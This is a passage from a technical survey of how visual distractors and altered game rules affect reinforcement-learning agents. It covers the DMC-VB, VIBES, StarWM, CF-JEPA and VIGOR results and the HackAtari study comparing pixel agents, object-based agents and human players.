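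Stone and colleagues measured this compounding but did not establish its cause. One possible explanation is that each distractor alone leaves the agent with some other reliable cue. If only the background changes, the body keeps its colour and its place in the picture, and if only the colours change, the body still stands out against a familiar background. When all three change, none of these cues is reliable. The agents also had to learn from much more varied images in the same 500,000 steps, so longer training might have reduced the effect.

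An agent that passes separate tests for backgrounds, colours and viewpoints may therefore still fail when all three change together, as they would for a real-world camera.

### Other ways to raise the difficulty

The strength of a distractor can also depend on how much of the picture it covers and what it looks like. *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) placed distracting videos in windows covering 25%, 39% and 100% of a 64-by-64-pixel frame. In its main experiments, about a third of the background videos showed a body like the one the agent controlled, making prerecorded movements. The agent can't tell the two bodies apart by appearance, so it has to work out which one responds to its actions.

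Scores from two papers that both mention "natural video" may not be comparable, because the videos can differ in details such as colour. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) tested its agents on plain scenes, on coloured balls bouncing behind the body and on natural video. It kept the videos in full colour, and notes that earlier work had turned them grey, which may have made the task easier.

For *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) built a two-dimensional platform game to run this kind of controlled test. It has 34 pairs of training and test conditions, each isolating one kind of visual change. The success rate of a standard PPO agent with a convolutional network often collapsed when the background was new or the lighting or colouring of the whole image changed. Changes to the look of the player's character did comparatively little harm. Similarly, in DM Control, agents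 trained on plain scenes coped far better with recoloured bodies than with new backgrounds.

They also give a formal account of how a visual change lowers the score. Let O_ξ(o | s) be the probability that the game draws image o when the task state is s, where ξ stands for the visual settings. A pixel policy π(a | o) that reacts only to the current observation then behaves like a policy that reads the state:

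π_ξ(a | s) = Σ_o π(a | o) O_ξ(o | s).

The agent's expected score under the settings ξ equals the score that π_ξ would earn if it read the state directly. A visual change can therefore affect the score only by changing which actions the agent takes in each state. Scores need not fall in proportion to the strength of a distractor, because a slight change that alters the action at a crucial jump can lower the score far more than a dramatic change that leaves every action the same. In several of the tests, the character kept running forwards but no longer completed the level, and the average reward partly hid this failure.

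### Policies that read the true state

*DMC-VB* tests how well an agent could do if it did not have to deal with the image, which the experiments above leave open. It records the same behaviour in DM Control both as images and as the true state of the body, a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds. The researchers first trained expert agents on the states and recorded 1 million steps for each dataset. They then used behavioural cloning, training new policies to copy the recorded actions when given either the images or the states.

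The static condition has a still background image, a random camera position and varied body colours. In the dynamic condition the background is a video and the camera moves. The researchers tested the agents with new distractors of the same kinds as in training. The table gives the average rewards of policies that copied an expert:

| Task | True state | Images, no distractors | Images, static | Images, dynamic |
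|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (two legs, walking) | 960 | 948 | 932 | 913 |
| Cheetah (running) | 890 | 861 | 493 | 329 |
| Humanoid (walking) | 780 | 587 | 103 | 82 |

The paper describes the gap between states and images as minimal on clean scenes and much wider with dynamic distractors. This is accurate for Cheetah, where the gap grows from 3% to 63% of the state policy's score, but for Walker it grows only from 1% to 5%. For Humanoid, the hardest body, the gap is already 25% on clean scenes and reaches 89% with distractors, so distractors do not account for all of it. On both Cheetah and Humanoid, most of the damage appeared before anything in the background moved.

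With dynamic distractors, image policies scored higher when they copied recordings of a mediocre agent rather than an expert, averaging 417 against 329 on Cheetah and 238 against 82 on Humanoid. The researchers suggest that the mediocre agents had visited a wider range of situations, so their imitators were less likely to end up somewhere unfamiliar. If so, distractors lower scores partly because a misread image leads to a bad action, which puts the body in a position that the expert's recordings don't include.

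The state policy has only one score per task because its input does not include the background, the camera or the colour of the body, so distractors cannot affect it. Its score of 890 on Cheetah is roughly what an image policy could achieve if its network recovered the state perfectly. This upper bound is approximate because both kinds of policy learn from limited data, and image policies occasionally scored a few points higher.

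This result isn't evidence that symbolic inputs resist irrelevant features, because the state policy never received any. To test resistance, an experiment would have to add irrelevant entries to its input list or derive that list from distracting images.

*DMC-VB* includes something close to the second of these tests. The researchers trained an image network to predict the true state, froze it, and then trained a policy on 64 numbers from inside the network. On Cheetah this policy scored 888 on clean scenes, almost the same as the state policy, but only 492 with static distractors and 326 with dynamic ones. These scores are close to those of the ordinary image policy. On Humanoid it did worse than the ordinary image policy in all three conditions, scoring 116 on clean scenes and 45 with dynamic distractors. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to quantities such as speed, which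 were hard for the network to predict from images. This is an imperfect test of extracted symbols, because the policy did not receive a finished list of joint angles, but it shows that training a network to recover the state did not make the policy as robust as one given the state itself.

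## Training a visual encoder to discard distractors

Four methods from 2026 change what a network keeps from the image instead of training it to recover the true state, and none of them needs an object list or a segmentation map. All four use world models, in which an encoder turns each image into a latent (a short list of numbers) and a dynamics model predicts the next latent from the current one and the agent's action. The agent plans or trains its policy with these predictions, so irrelevant content in the latent can lead to bad actions even if the encoder also captures the body correctly.

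### Why reconstruction favours the background

DreamerV3 trains its encoder partly through reconstruction. A decoder network redraws the image from the latent, and the reconstruction loss adds up the errors over all the pixels with equal weight. A small improvement in every background pixel can therefore reduce the loss more than a large improvement in the agent's pixels. If the agent covers 120 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 by 64 image, about 97% of the pixels in the loss are background. Lowering the error by 0.01 in each of the 3,976 background pixels reduces the loss by 39.8, while removing an error of 0.3 from each of the agent's pixels reduces it by 36.

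A still background does little damage because the decoder can learn to draw it without any information from the latent, but a changing background takes up room in the latent at every step. Dreamer models also assume that, once the latent is known, earlier images add nothing to the prediction of the current one. Earlier frames of a video do help predict the next frame, so the latent has to carry information about the video from step to step.

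Researchers call the underlying problem objective mismatch. The model is trained to predict everything on the screen accurately, but the agent needs a model that leads to good actions. Freed and colleagues point out that training can then produce a model that is poor for control, even though the same network could have represented a better one.

*StarWM* measured the effect with a coloured object that covers about 2% to 20% of the image. Actions change its shape, size and colour, while its position and the video frame behind it are random at every step. Small networks trained to read these properties from DreamerV3's latents identified the shape 69% of the time from the current latent but only 29% of the time after 15 predicted steps, when guessing would give 25%. The latents recorded the random position almost exactly, although it is useless for prediction.

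### Bisimulation

Freed and colleagues replace reconstruction with an objective based on bisimulation, a definition of when two situations are equivalent for an agent. They apply it to histories, meaning all the images and actions up to a given moment. A way of grouping histories is a bisimulation relation if any two histories H and H′ in the same group satisfy

R(H, a) = R(H′, a) and P(G | H, a) = P(G | H′, a)

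for every action a and every group G. Here R is the distribution of the immediate reward, and P(G | H, a) is the probability that the next history falls in group G. In words, the same action must bring the same rewards and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities.

Suppose an arm can be on the left or the right, with a video of the sea or a street behind it. The agent earns a reward when the arm is on the left, and the video affects neither the arm nor the reward. Grouping the four combinations by the arm's position gives a bisimulation relation with two groups. Putting all four in one group violates the definition because their rewards differ. Keeping each combination in its own group satisfies the definition but still distinguishes the videos. The useful relation is the coarsest one, which merges as many combinations as the definition allows.

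### The training objective of VIBES

The method, VIBES (variational inference for bisimulation-based encoded states), keeps Dreamer's procedure of training a policy on predicted latents but changes how the world model learns. Let z_t be the latent, o_t the image, a_t the action and r_t the reward at step t. Training maximises the average over the recorded data of

Σ_t [ log p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) − log q(z_t | z_{<t}, o_{<t}, a_{<t}) + log p(r_t | z_t, a_t) ].

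The last term, the reward term, is high when the latent and the action are enough to predict the reward. The first two terms form the dynamics term, which compares two predictions of the next latent. The dynamics model p predicts it from only the previous latent and action, while a separate network q, called the adversary, predicts it from all the earlier images and actions.

If the encoder has dropped something that helps to predict the next latent, the adversary can still get it from the earlier images. Suppose the adversary gives the correct next latent a probability of 0.8 and the dynamics model gives it 0.2. The dynamics term is then log 0.2 − log 0.8, or about −1.39. If both give 0.8, the term is zero. With an ideal adversary, the term's average can't rise above zero, so the encoder improves the objective by keeping the information the dynamics model lacks. The adversary is so named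 because it trains to predict as well as possible, which lowers the objective. Freed and colleagues alternate the two kinds of update and give the adversary a higher learning rate so that it keeps up with the encoder.

Together, the two parts of the objective also make the latent represent things that affect the reward only later. In a game about dodging missiles, the reward term requires the latent to represent a missile that is hitting the player. To predict that latent, the previous latent must represent a missile one step away, and so on back to when the missile appeared.

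VIBES starts from the same kind of probability bound as Dreamer but lets each image depend directly on earlier images. The probability of the image then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the bound and cancels out, so no part of the objective measures pixels and the method needs no decoder.

### Why the latent has to be limited

Freed and colleagues prove that, with an ideal adversary, the objective equals

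C − Δ − M,

where C is a constant. Δ measures how much the history reveals about the next latent and the reward beyond what the current latent reveals, and M measures the errors of the dynamics and reward models. An encoder that keeps only the arm's position can bring Δ to zero, at least in an idealised version without noise. So can an encoder that keeps the arm and the whole video. The objective ensures that the latent is sufficient for its purpose but does not by itself remove a distractor, a limitation that Freed and colleagues acknowledge.

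The latent's limited capacity pushes the encoder to discard distractors. The latent is a vector of 50 numbers. The network scales the vector of their means to length 1, and the encoder adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, such a latent can carry at most about 191 bits per step, whereas an uncompressed 84 by 84 colour image takes 169,344 bits.

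This limit is too low for a detailed picture but more than enough to identify a background. Picking out one of four training videos takes 2 bits, and picking out the current frame takes a few more. Storing the scenery therefore uses up scarce capacity, but the encoder can still keep some trace of it. Freed and colleagues have no proof that the limit removes distractors, so the evidence for it is experimental. The noise also makes exact sufficiency unattainable, so the working method can only approach the exact bisimulation relation in their proof.

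### Results with all three distractors

The main test uses the easy, moving level of the Distracting Control Suite. The agents trained for 500,000 steps with four background videos, and the researchers tested them on four others. The table gives the average scores out of 1,000:

| Method | Mean | Ball in cup | Cartpole | Cheetah | Finger | Reacher | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBC | 68 | 99 | 119 | 62 | 10 | 89 | 29 |
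| DreamerV3 | 277 | 103 | 339 | 309 | 33 | 332 | 547 |
| QT-Opt + RAD | 343 | 490 | 467 | 170 | 393 | 428 | 109 |
| CURL | 391 | 102 | 432 | 233 | 648 | 253 | 678 |
| CoRe | 586 | 798 | 499 | 423 | 713 | 340 | 744 |
| HRSSM | 599 | 591 | 651 | 454 | 688 | 598 | 611 |
| VIBES | 701 | 844 | 696 | 489 | 670 | 930 | 574 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 593 | 658 | 436 | 469 | 925 | 556 |
| VIBES with reconstruction | 417 | 144 | 543 | 469 | 347 | 360 | 639 |

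Four more methods averaged between 173 and 275. CURL trains an encoder to match two crops of the same image, while CoRe trains one to match each image with a prediction made from earlier steps. DBC and HRSSM both use bisimulation, which trains the distances between latents to reflect how differently situations behave. HRSSM also hides parts of the image during training. DBC's average of 68 shows that using bisimulation is not enough if the training approximates it badly.

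VIBES had the highest average, and its lead over every other method was statistically significant. But its lead over HRSSM depends heavily on Reacher, the only task on which the two differed significantly. Without Reacher, the gap between their averages would shrink from 102 points to about 56. CoRe and CURL were significantly better than VIBES on Walker. Some of the other methods' scores, including those for CoRe and CURL, come from earlier papers, so differences in set-up may also have affected the ranking.

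The last two rows isolate the effect of the objective better because they keep the VIBES architecture. Dropping reconstruction raised the average from 417 to 606, and adding the adversary raised it to 701. But reconstruction made little difference on Cheetah and gave a somewhat higher score on Walker, and Freed and colleagues leave the reason open. They suggest that the adversary helps most when the image doesn't show all of the body's state. If the image shows the full state and the body moves predictably, the adversary's term is constant and doesn't affect training.

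Even the best average is below the 836 that SAC with RAD scored on plain scenes in Stone and colleagues' experiments. The paper gives no score for VIBES on plain scenes, so its relative drop is unknown.

### Real rooms and a hundred-link swimmer

Freed and colleagues also tested VIBES on Realistic ManiSkill, where a robot arm lifts a cube or turns a tap in front of a picture of a real room. Each episode uses one of 88 rooms, and the same rooms appear in training and testing. VIBES scored 562 on the cube and 757 on the tap, while DreamerV3 scored 607 and 851. Neither difference was significant with six runs each, though this doesn't prove that the methods are equally good. DreamerV3 had 10.5 million learned parameters to VIBES's roughly 3.3 million, and it trained on about twice as much experience. A smaller DreamerV3 with 0.7 million parameters scored 435 on the cube and 105 on the tap. So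 a large enough model trained by reconstruction can perform well despite a background that stays still during an episode.

DreamerV3 and VIBES differed more in their latents than in their scores. For each image, the researchers found the five most similar latents from other episodes and counted how many came from the same room. About 41% did for DreamerV3 on both tasks, compared with 8% for VIBES on the cube and 6% on the tap. An encoder that ignored the room completely would score about 1%, so VIBES had discarded most, but not all, of the information about the background.

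VIBES also works without images. In one task, the agent steers a simulated snake with 100 links towards a target, using 401 numbers that describe joint angles, speeds and the direction of the target. It sets four parameters of a wave that passes along the body instead of controlling each joint separately. Over four runs, VIBES learned faster and scored higher than DreamerV3 and the reconstruction version. The researchers added no irrelevant numbers to the input, so this result shows that the objective can handle a long input but doesn't show whether it removes noise.

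### Deciding where reconstruction applies

Reconstruction makes the latent retain visual detail, an advantage that VIBES gives up. *StarWM* keeps reconstruction but limits the area it influences. Its encoder divides the image into an 8 by 8 grid, and an attention module assigns weights to the cells. The high-weight cells supply the world model's latent. A separate network reconstructs the rest of the image, and the agent does not use this network when it predicts the future.

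The researchers block the reconstruction loss's training signal before it reaches the attention weights, which are trained by two other tasks instead. The first is to infer the agent's action from two consecutive images, which draws attention to whatever the action moved. The second is to recognise which images are neighbours in time, which favours anything that stays consistent during an episode and differs between episodes.

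With plain backgrounds, ordered video and shuffled video frames, the agents earned these average scores over six control tasks:

| Method | Plain background | Video in order | Shuffled frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 826 | 165 | 247 |
| R2-Dreamer | not reported | 574 | 140 |
| StarWM | 794 | 437 | 472 |
| StarWM with reward prediction | not reported | 538 | 542 |

R2-Dreamer, which has no decoder and removes redundancy between the numbers in its latent, did best on ordered video and worst on shuffled frames. Testing only one kind of video would have misrepresented its robustness. StarWM with reward prediction handled both kinds about equally well, but it scored only about 65% of what DreamerV3 scored on a plain background. Training was also longer with ordered video, which makes that condition look somewhat easier than it was.

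Despite its average score, StarWM failed badly in Ball in cup, where the agent moves a cup to catch a hanging ball. It scored 948 on a plain background, but 114 with ordered video and 98 with shuffled frames. The ball moves only as a side effect of the cup's movement, so a single action explains little of its motion. The ball also isn't consistent enough for StarWM to attend to it on that basis. Predicting rewards raised the score to about 303 with both kinds of video.

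In Reacher, a distractor can displace relevant content. The target stays still during an episode and moves between episodes, so the encoder can learn to identify it through the second training task. StarWM scored 690 with shuffled frames but 391 with ordered video, because ordered video is also consistent within an episode and different between episodes. Adding reward prediction raised the score with ordered video to 789.

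### Separating what the agent controls

*CF-JEPA* divides the latent itself. Its world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts future latents instead of pixels. This doesn't guarantee robustness, because a JEPA can also collapse, meaning its encoder gives nearly the same latent for every image, which makes its predictions accurate but useless.

The CF-JEPA latent has 192 numbers. Training requires the encoder to let one network work out the agent's action from changes in the first 128, and penalises it if another network can do so from the remaining 64. The dynamics model for those 64 numbers doesn't receive the action. To reach a goal given as an image, the agent plans with only the 128 controllable numbers.

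The distractors are coloured rectangles that slide along the edges of the image and never cover the task. The researchers compared the method with LeWM, which has no action-prediction task, and SMWM, which predicts actions from the whole latent. They trained each model with the number of distractors shown. The scores are success rates:

| Task | Distractors | LeWM | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
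| Reacher | 0 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Reacher | 2 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| PushT (pushing a block) | 0 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| PushT | 2 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| PushT | 16 | not reported | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| PushT | 64 | not reported | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| TwoRoom (moving between rooms) | 0 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| TwoRoom | 2 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| TwoRoom | 32 | not reported | 0.46 | 0.82 |

CF-JEPA declined more slowly than SMWM as the number of distractors grew, and it didn't collapse in any test. But LeWM did much better than CF-JEPA on the plain versions of Reacher and PushT. CF-JEPA even improved on PushT when two distractors appeared. The researchers suspect that the plain scene has nothing uncontrollable in it, so useful information filled the 64 numbers that the planner ignores.

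In a fourth task, moving a cube with a robot arm, SMWM and CF-JEPA still succeeded about 70% of the time with 128 distractors, but that score does not by itself show that they were robust. The arm's controller accepts target positions directly, so the agents needed the goal image but not the current one. Their success rate stayed the same even when the researchers moved the robot out of the image. In a robot task that did require the agents to see the arm, with 16 distractors, CF-JEPA scored 0.83 and SMWM 0.79 when they had to come within 6 cm of the goal. When they had to come within 2 cm, CF-JEPA scored 0.35 and SMWM 0.22.

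### Data augmentation and the designer's knowledge

All the agents above trained with distractors present. Data augmentation is meant to prepare an agent for distractors absent from its training scenes. It alters the training images while keeping the actions and rewards the same. If a designer blends a random photograph into an image, the network receives two different pictures of the same task state and learns to treat them alike.

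Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, argue that discarding distractors is harder for world models than for policies that react directly to each image. An altered image changes the latent, and the dynamics model builds each prediction on the previous one, so the error can grow. Their method shifts all the training images by a few pixels and blends photographs of places into half of them. It then trains the model so that predictions starting from an image with a photograph match the latents of later images without one, and so that the two versions of the same image have matching latents.

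The agents trained on plain scenes and then, without further learning, faced seven kinds of change, including new colours, backgrounds, lighting and camera positions. On six DM Control tasks, VIGOR averaged 778, compared with 752 for the next best method and 599 for TD-MPC2, the world-model agent it builds on. On four robot tasks, it averaged 132, compared with 92 for the next best method and 40 for TD-MPC2. Its lead over the next best method on the robot tasks is less clear, because it falls from 44% to 16% when the average leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores.

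The averages of 778 and 701 aren't comparable because, in DM Control, the researchers tested each kind of change separately, whereas VIBES was tested with three at once. VIGOR's scores also fell as the changes became stronger. On the two robot tasks that Park and colleagues used to study its parts, it averaged 332 at the easy level, 237 at hard and 146 at extreme.

The agent's performance depends heavily on how augmentation is used in training. When Park and colleagues blended photographs into every image and left out the shifts, the agent kept only 48% of the full method's score on two DM Control tasks. Without prediction matching, it kept 89% on those tasks but 46% on the robot tasks.

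Freed and colleagues object that augmentation builds in the designer's knowledge of what is irrelevant, which partly defeats the purpose of a general learning method. Changing an image's colours is harmless if colour doesn't matter, but if the agent needs to tell a red key from a blue one, it would teach the agent to confuse them. Mirroring an image swaps left and right, so the correct action may change as well. Choosing augmentations is the same kind of decision as choosing which properties to put in an object list.

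Park and colleagues argue that their method does not depend on a particular augmentation. They replaced the photographs with random texture changes and the removal of some spatial frequencies, and the agents stayed robust on three tasks. This partly answers the objection, because the designer does not need to foresee the exact distractor. But all three alterations preserve the scene's layout, so the designer still has to assume that the task depends on geometry rather than appearance. Rotating the camera breaks that assumption, and Park and colleagues report that their agents still have difficulty with it.

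### What each method treats as irrelevant

Every method needs some signal to separate relevant content from distractors, and each signal fails in some cases. CF-JEPA uses control as its signal, on the assumption that the uncontrollable part of a scene never affects the controllable part. This assumption suits rectangles sliding along the edge of the screen but not many games. In Doom, for example, a missile moves independently of the player's actions but can still kill the player, and CF-JEPA would tend to put it in the part of the latent that its planner ignores.

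VIBES avoids this error because a missile affects later rewards. But it needs informative rewards and has to learn a new latent when the reward changes, whereas CF-JEPA learns without rewards and can pursue any goal that an image shows. StarWM can learn with or without rewards, but it did better on the ball and the target with them. Its grid creates another problem for games, because each of the 64 cells covers 8 by 8 pixels of a 64 by 64 image, which the researchers warn can be too coarse for tiny objects.

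## Atari games with changed colours and simplified rules

HackAtari is a tool that alters Atari games so that researchers can test agents on versions not seen in training. In 2025, Blüml and colleagues used it to compare agents that read pixels, masks or object lists, and they asked people to play some of the same altered games. Some alterations only change colours, while others change the rules, for instance by stopping the traffic or removing the enemies.

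### Altering a game through its memory

Researchers can change the rules of Atari games by overwriting the emulated console's memory while a game is running, which avoids the need to edit the games' proprietary code. For example, a program can stop a car by repeatedly resetting the memory cell that holds its position. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced a tool for making such changes, and by 2025 the tool offered more than 224 variations of more than 33 games. In Breakout, where the player uses a paddle and ball to knock out blocks, it offers five colours for the paddle and five for the blocks. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the 25 resulting combinations as tests.

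Most variations make a game easier, and Blüml and colleagues chose them for that reason. When an agent fails at a harder game, the added difficulty may be the cause. An agent that fails at an easier game must have some other problem. These are some of the variations they used:

| Game | Task | Alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Outbox an opponent | The player's boxer turns red |
| Breakout | Knock out blocks with a ball | The paddle and ball turn red |
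| Freeway | Lead a chicken across a road | The cars stop |
| Seaquest | Steer a submarine, shoot enemies and rescue divers | The enemies disappear |
| Kangaroo | Climb to a young kangaroo | The monkeys and coconuts disappear |
| Frostbite | Jump between ice blocks to build an igloo | The blocks line up and stay still |
| Space Invaders | Shoot aliens from behind shields | The shields move 1 or 3 pixels to the right |

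Only the colour changes alter a nuisance feature in the strict sense, because they change n but leave the reward and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) the same. Stopping the cars in Freeway changes P(s′ | s, a), since a car that used to move now stays where it is. A policy that is completely unaffected by nuisance features can therefore still fail when the rules change.

The main comparison covers 17 games, with 30 variations according to the text and 32 according to the appendix. Only five of the 32 change only colours. Removing the mountains from the shooting game StarGunner may be a sixth purely visual change, if the mountains are only scenery. An average over all the variations therefore mostly measures how agents cope with new rules and layouts.

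### The agents and the test

Six of the agents read pixels: DQN, three variants of it (MDQN, C51 and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA. IMPALA learns from many copies of a game at once and uses a more complex image network than the others.

The object-based agents all trained with PPO. Four of them read masks, a type of input from a separate study called OCCAM. Masks are images that keep the objects and remove the background. Object masks keep each object's pixels, while binary masks replace every object with a plain white shape. Class masks give each type of object its own shade, and planes give each type its own image. A fifth agent feeds a vector of object properties into a neural network. The last, SCoBots, also reads object properties but chooses its actions with a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests that people can follow.

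Every agent trained on 200 million frames of the original game, or about 926 hours of play at 60 frames per second. Blüml and colleagues trained some of the agents themselves and took most from public collections. They ran each agent for 30 episodes per game and variation, without further training. A quarter of the time, the game repeated the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one, which stops an agent from succeeding with a memorised sequence.

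The researchers' measure of an alteration's effect, which subtracts random play as explained earlier, is negative when an agent gets worse, zero when it stays the same and positive when it improves. A formula that fits this description is

C = (S′ − R′) / (S − R) − 1,

where S and R are the scores of the agent and of random play in the original game, and S′ and R′ are their scores in the altered one. In Space Invaders, for instance, SCoBots fell from 335 to 266 when the shields moved 3 pixels, while random play went from 138 to 126. The raw score dropped by 21%, but C is 140/197 − 1, a loss of 29%.

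The formula does not work if the agent was no better than random play in the original game. IMPALA scored 45 in the original Bowling, where random play scored 63. SCoBots scored 0 in Kangaroo both with and without the monkeys, so its stable score is not a sign of robustness.

### Scores after colour changes and rule changes

The table gives the scores before and after two colour changes and two rule changes. The people in the second row were not experts.

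| Player | Boxing, red player | Breakout, red paddle and ball | Freeway, stopped cars | Seaquest, no enemies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 1.5 → 1.1 | 1.3 → 1.0 | 0 → 0.5 | 70 → 0 |
| People | −2.8 → −0.9 | 8.4 → 10.3 | 17.7 → 35.8 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| DQN, pixels | 92 → −2 | 123 → 4 | 27 → 0 | 5,916 → 268 |
| PPO, pixels | 99 → −1 | 391 → 4 | 31 → 7.6 | 1,836 → 0 |
| IMPALA, pixels | 94 → −3 | 303 → 76 | 33 → 35 | 951 → 0 |
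| Object masks | 94 → 80 | 216 → 99 | 33 → 0 | 1,656 → 0 |
| Binary masks | 96 → 96 | 259 → 256 | 33 → 0 | 732 → 0 |
| Class masks | 94 → 95 | 222 → 216 | 32 → 32 | 1,832 → 0 |
| Planes | 97 → 96 | 371 → 390 | 33 → 19 | 2,013 → 0 |
| Object vector | 87 → 87 | 38 → 38 | 31 → 0 | 293 → 0 |
| SCoBots | 51 → 51 | 21 → 21 | 30 → 41 | 293 → 0 |

The SCoBots scores for Boxing are doubtful, because the appendix prints the same values and confidence intervals for SCoBots in Bowling.

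### New colours

In Boxing, all six pixel agents lost their entire advantage over random play when their boxer turned red. In Breakout, PPO kept about 1% of its score. New colours did even more harm in River Raid, where PPO's score fell from 16,186 to 368, well below the 1,476 that random play earned.

Not every new colour had this effect. When all the blocks in Breakout were red, PPO scored 413, slightly more than in the original, although i-DQN fell from 259 to 103. In Freeway, PPO's score fell only from 31 to 25 when all the cars were black. The effect of a colour change therefore depends on which object changes and which agent is playing.

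The agents that use masks show the cause most clearly because they share a learning algorithm with the PPO pixel agent and differ from it in their input. In red Breakout, the agent with object masks, which remove the background but keep the objects' colours, still lost more than half its score. The agent with binary masks, which also remove those colours, lost about 1%, so the protection came mainly from hiding the feature that changed.

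The agent with the object vector scored 38 in Breakout under every colour scheme, with the same confidence interval each time. Its input has no entry for colour, so the same starting conditions lead to the same game whatever the colours are. This is the invariance by design described in the first section. Here it came with a low score, as PPO scored ten times as much from pixels in the original Breakout.

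Atari agents usually receive the screen in grey, so they can detect a new colour only as a change in brightness. If the red boxer is about as bright as the floor of the ring, the agent may be unable to make it out, though people still see it clearly. Part of the drop would then come from missing information. The paper doesn't report how much the new colours contrast with their surroundings in the grey images.

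### New rules

Object-based input gave no such protection in Seaquest. With the enemies removed, all six object-based agents scored 0. So did three of the pixel agents, including C51, which had scored 123,623 in the original game. Removing the enemies also removes the points for shooting them, which is probably why random play fell from 70 to 0. But people scored more than four times as much as in the original, so the altered game still offered plenty of points.

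Freeway shows how irregular the failures were. With the cars stopped, people doubled their score and SCoBots rose from 30 to 41, while the agent with the object vector fell from 31 to 0. PPO scored 7.6 in that variation and 39 in another where the cars stop at the edge of the screen, but IMPALA scored 35 in the first and 11 in the second. PPO and IMPALA were almost equally good at the original game, so it's hard to attribute their failures to one cue that all agents had learned.

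In Frostbite, human scores rose from 1,373 to 7,540 when the ice blocks were lined up and stood still. SCoBots fell from 1,931 to 70, and the agent with the object vector fell from 2,821 to 60. Both had outscored the PPO pixel agent in the original game, so poor play there doesn't explain their drops.

Shifting the shields in Space Invaders falls between the two kinds of change. Shields block shots, so their position is relevant, but according to Blüml and colleagues people often don't notice such a small shift. A 1-pixel shift cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314, and a 3-pixel shift cut it to 475. PPO, which also reads pixels, scored 1,406 in the original game, 1,533 after the 1-pixel shift and 1,158 after the 3-pixel shift.

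### Averages across the variations

To combine the games, Blüml and colleagues used human-normalised scores, with an expert human as the reference. They then took the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The changes on this scale were:

| Agent | Input | Change |
|---|---|---|
| MDQN | Pixels | −1.4 |
| C51 (12 games) | Pixels | −1.4 |
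| DQN | Pixels | −1.3 |
| PPO | Pixels | −1.2 |
| i-DQN | Pixels | −1.0 |
| IMPALA | Pixels | −0.5 |
| PPO | Binary masks | −0.7 |
| PPO | Planes | −0.6 |
| PPO | Object vector | −0.6 |
| SCoBots | Object properties | −0.2 |

IMPALA lost more than half its score on 9 of the 15 games that people also played, but its average across the altered games stayed above the expert level, partly because its original scores were so high. In red Breakout, it lost 75% of its score, but the remaining 76 points were still more than twice the expert's 30.5. Some variations also award far more points. In an altered version of Asterix, where the player collects objects, the score for random play rose from 219 to 2,063 and IMPALA's rose from 3,543 to 240,218.

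Blüml and colleagues conclude that changing the network or the way an agent reasons helps more than changing the learning algorithm. IMPALA's results fit this conclusion but don't isolate the network's effect, because IMPALA also uses a different algorithm from the other pixel agents.

The reported 20% drop for SCoBots appears to mean 0.2 points on the expert scale, because a value such as −1.4 makes little sense as a share of a score. SCoBots scored below the expert in 11 of the 15 original games that people also played, so 0.2 points was probably more than 20% of its skill. The per-game results are clearer. SCoBots lost less than 30% of its skill, or improved, on 9 of the 15 games. It lost nearly all of its skill on most of the others, except Kangaroo, where it had shown no skill in the original game.

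### People playing the same variations

The researchers recruited participants online, aged 18 to 73, and avoided professional gamers. Each person practised the original version of one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test and then played one variation for 15 minutes.

Average scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. They fell from 997 to 674 on MsPacman, where the variation uses a different maze, and from 269 to 242 on Bank Heist, where the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The new maze is not obviously simpler, so a drop in an agent's score on MsPacman is weaker evidence of a flaw than a drop on Freeway.

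Blüml and colleagues report 128 participants in one part of the paper and 134 in another, and they had posted no corrected version by January 2026. With either number, about nine people played each game, so the averages are uncertain. For example, the confidence interval for the altered Frostbite runs from 1,369 to 15,306.

The human scores in Boxing are weak evidence of whether people keep a skill when a boxer's colour changes. People lost to the opponent in both versions and did worse than random play, so they had no skill to lose when the boxer was red, whereas the pixel agents had nearly perfect scores before the change.

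### Do the drops reveal shortcuts?

Blüml and colleagues infer that the agents rely on shortcuts, because a player who has learned the intended skill should do at least as well when the game gets easier. But people and agents were tested under different conditions. People had 15 minutes with the altered game and could learn from early mistakes. They also knew from everyday life that a parked car won't hit anyone. The agents could not improve, even after 29 failed episodes, because their networks stayed fixed.

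The researchers answer that the human study checks the difficulty of the variations. If people keep or improve their scores, the altered game is not harder, and added difficulty can't explain the agents' lower scores. They also define intelligence narrowly for this purpose, as the ability to adapt to such simplifications. To test whether some prior knowledge would help, they gave agents input already divided into objects. This solved most of the colour problem but not the problem of new rules.

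This answer supports the claim that the trained agents don't adapt as people do, but it gives less support to the claim that they rely on shortcuts. An agent may fail because the alteration removed a cue it used, or because the new screen is so unlike those it trained on that the network's output is more or less arbitrary. Blüml and colleagues note that a drop in performance on harder games may only reflect poor adaptation. The same applies to games that are easier for people, since their screens can still differ greatly from those in training. The altered Pong is stronger evidence of shortcuts because it removes one suspected cue but leaves the ball visible.

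The Kangaroo results suggest another explanation. The PPO pixel agent scored 13,525 in the original game and 0 in a version without monkeys or coconuts. Players earn points for punching monkeys as well as for collecting fruit and reaching the young kangaroo, so the agent had probably learned to stay and fight instead of climbing, which the score rewarded even though the game's story doesn't call for it. The agent may have read the screen correctly but learned a different goal from the one people have in mind. Changing the input format would not correct that.

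### Follow-up work in 2026

Object lists can themselves be more or less robust, depending on how they give positions. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, compared two agents with the same network. One received each object's position on the screen, and the other received positions relative to an anchor, usually the player's character. If p is the position of an object, q the position of the anchor and c a shift of the whole scene, then

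(p + c) − (q + c) = p − q.

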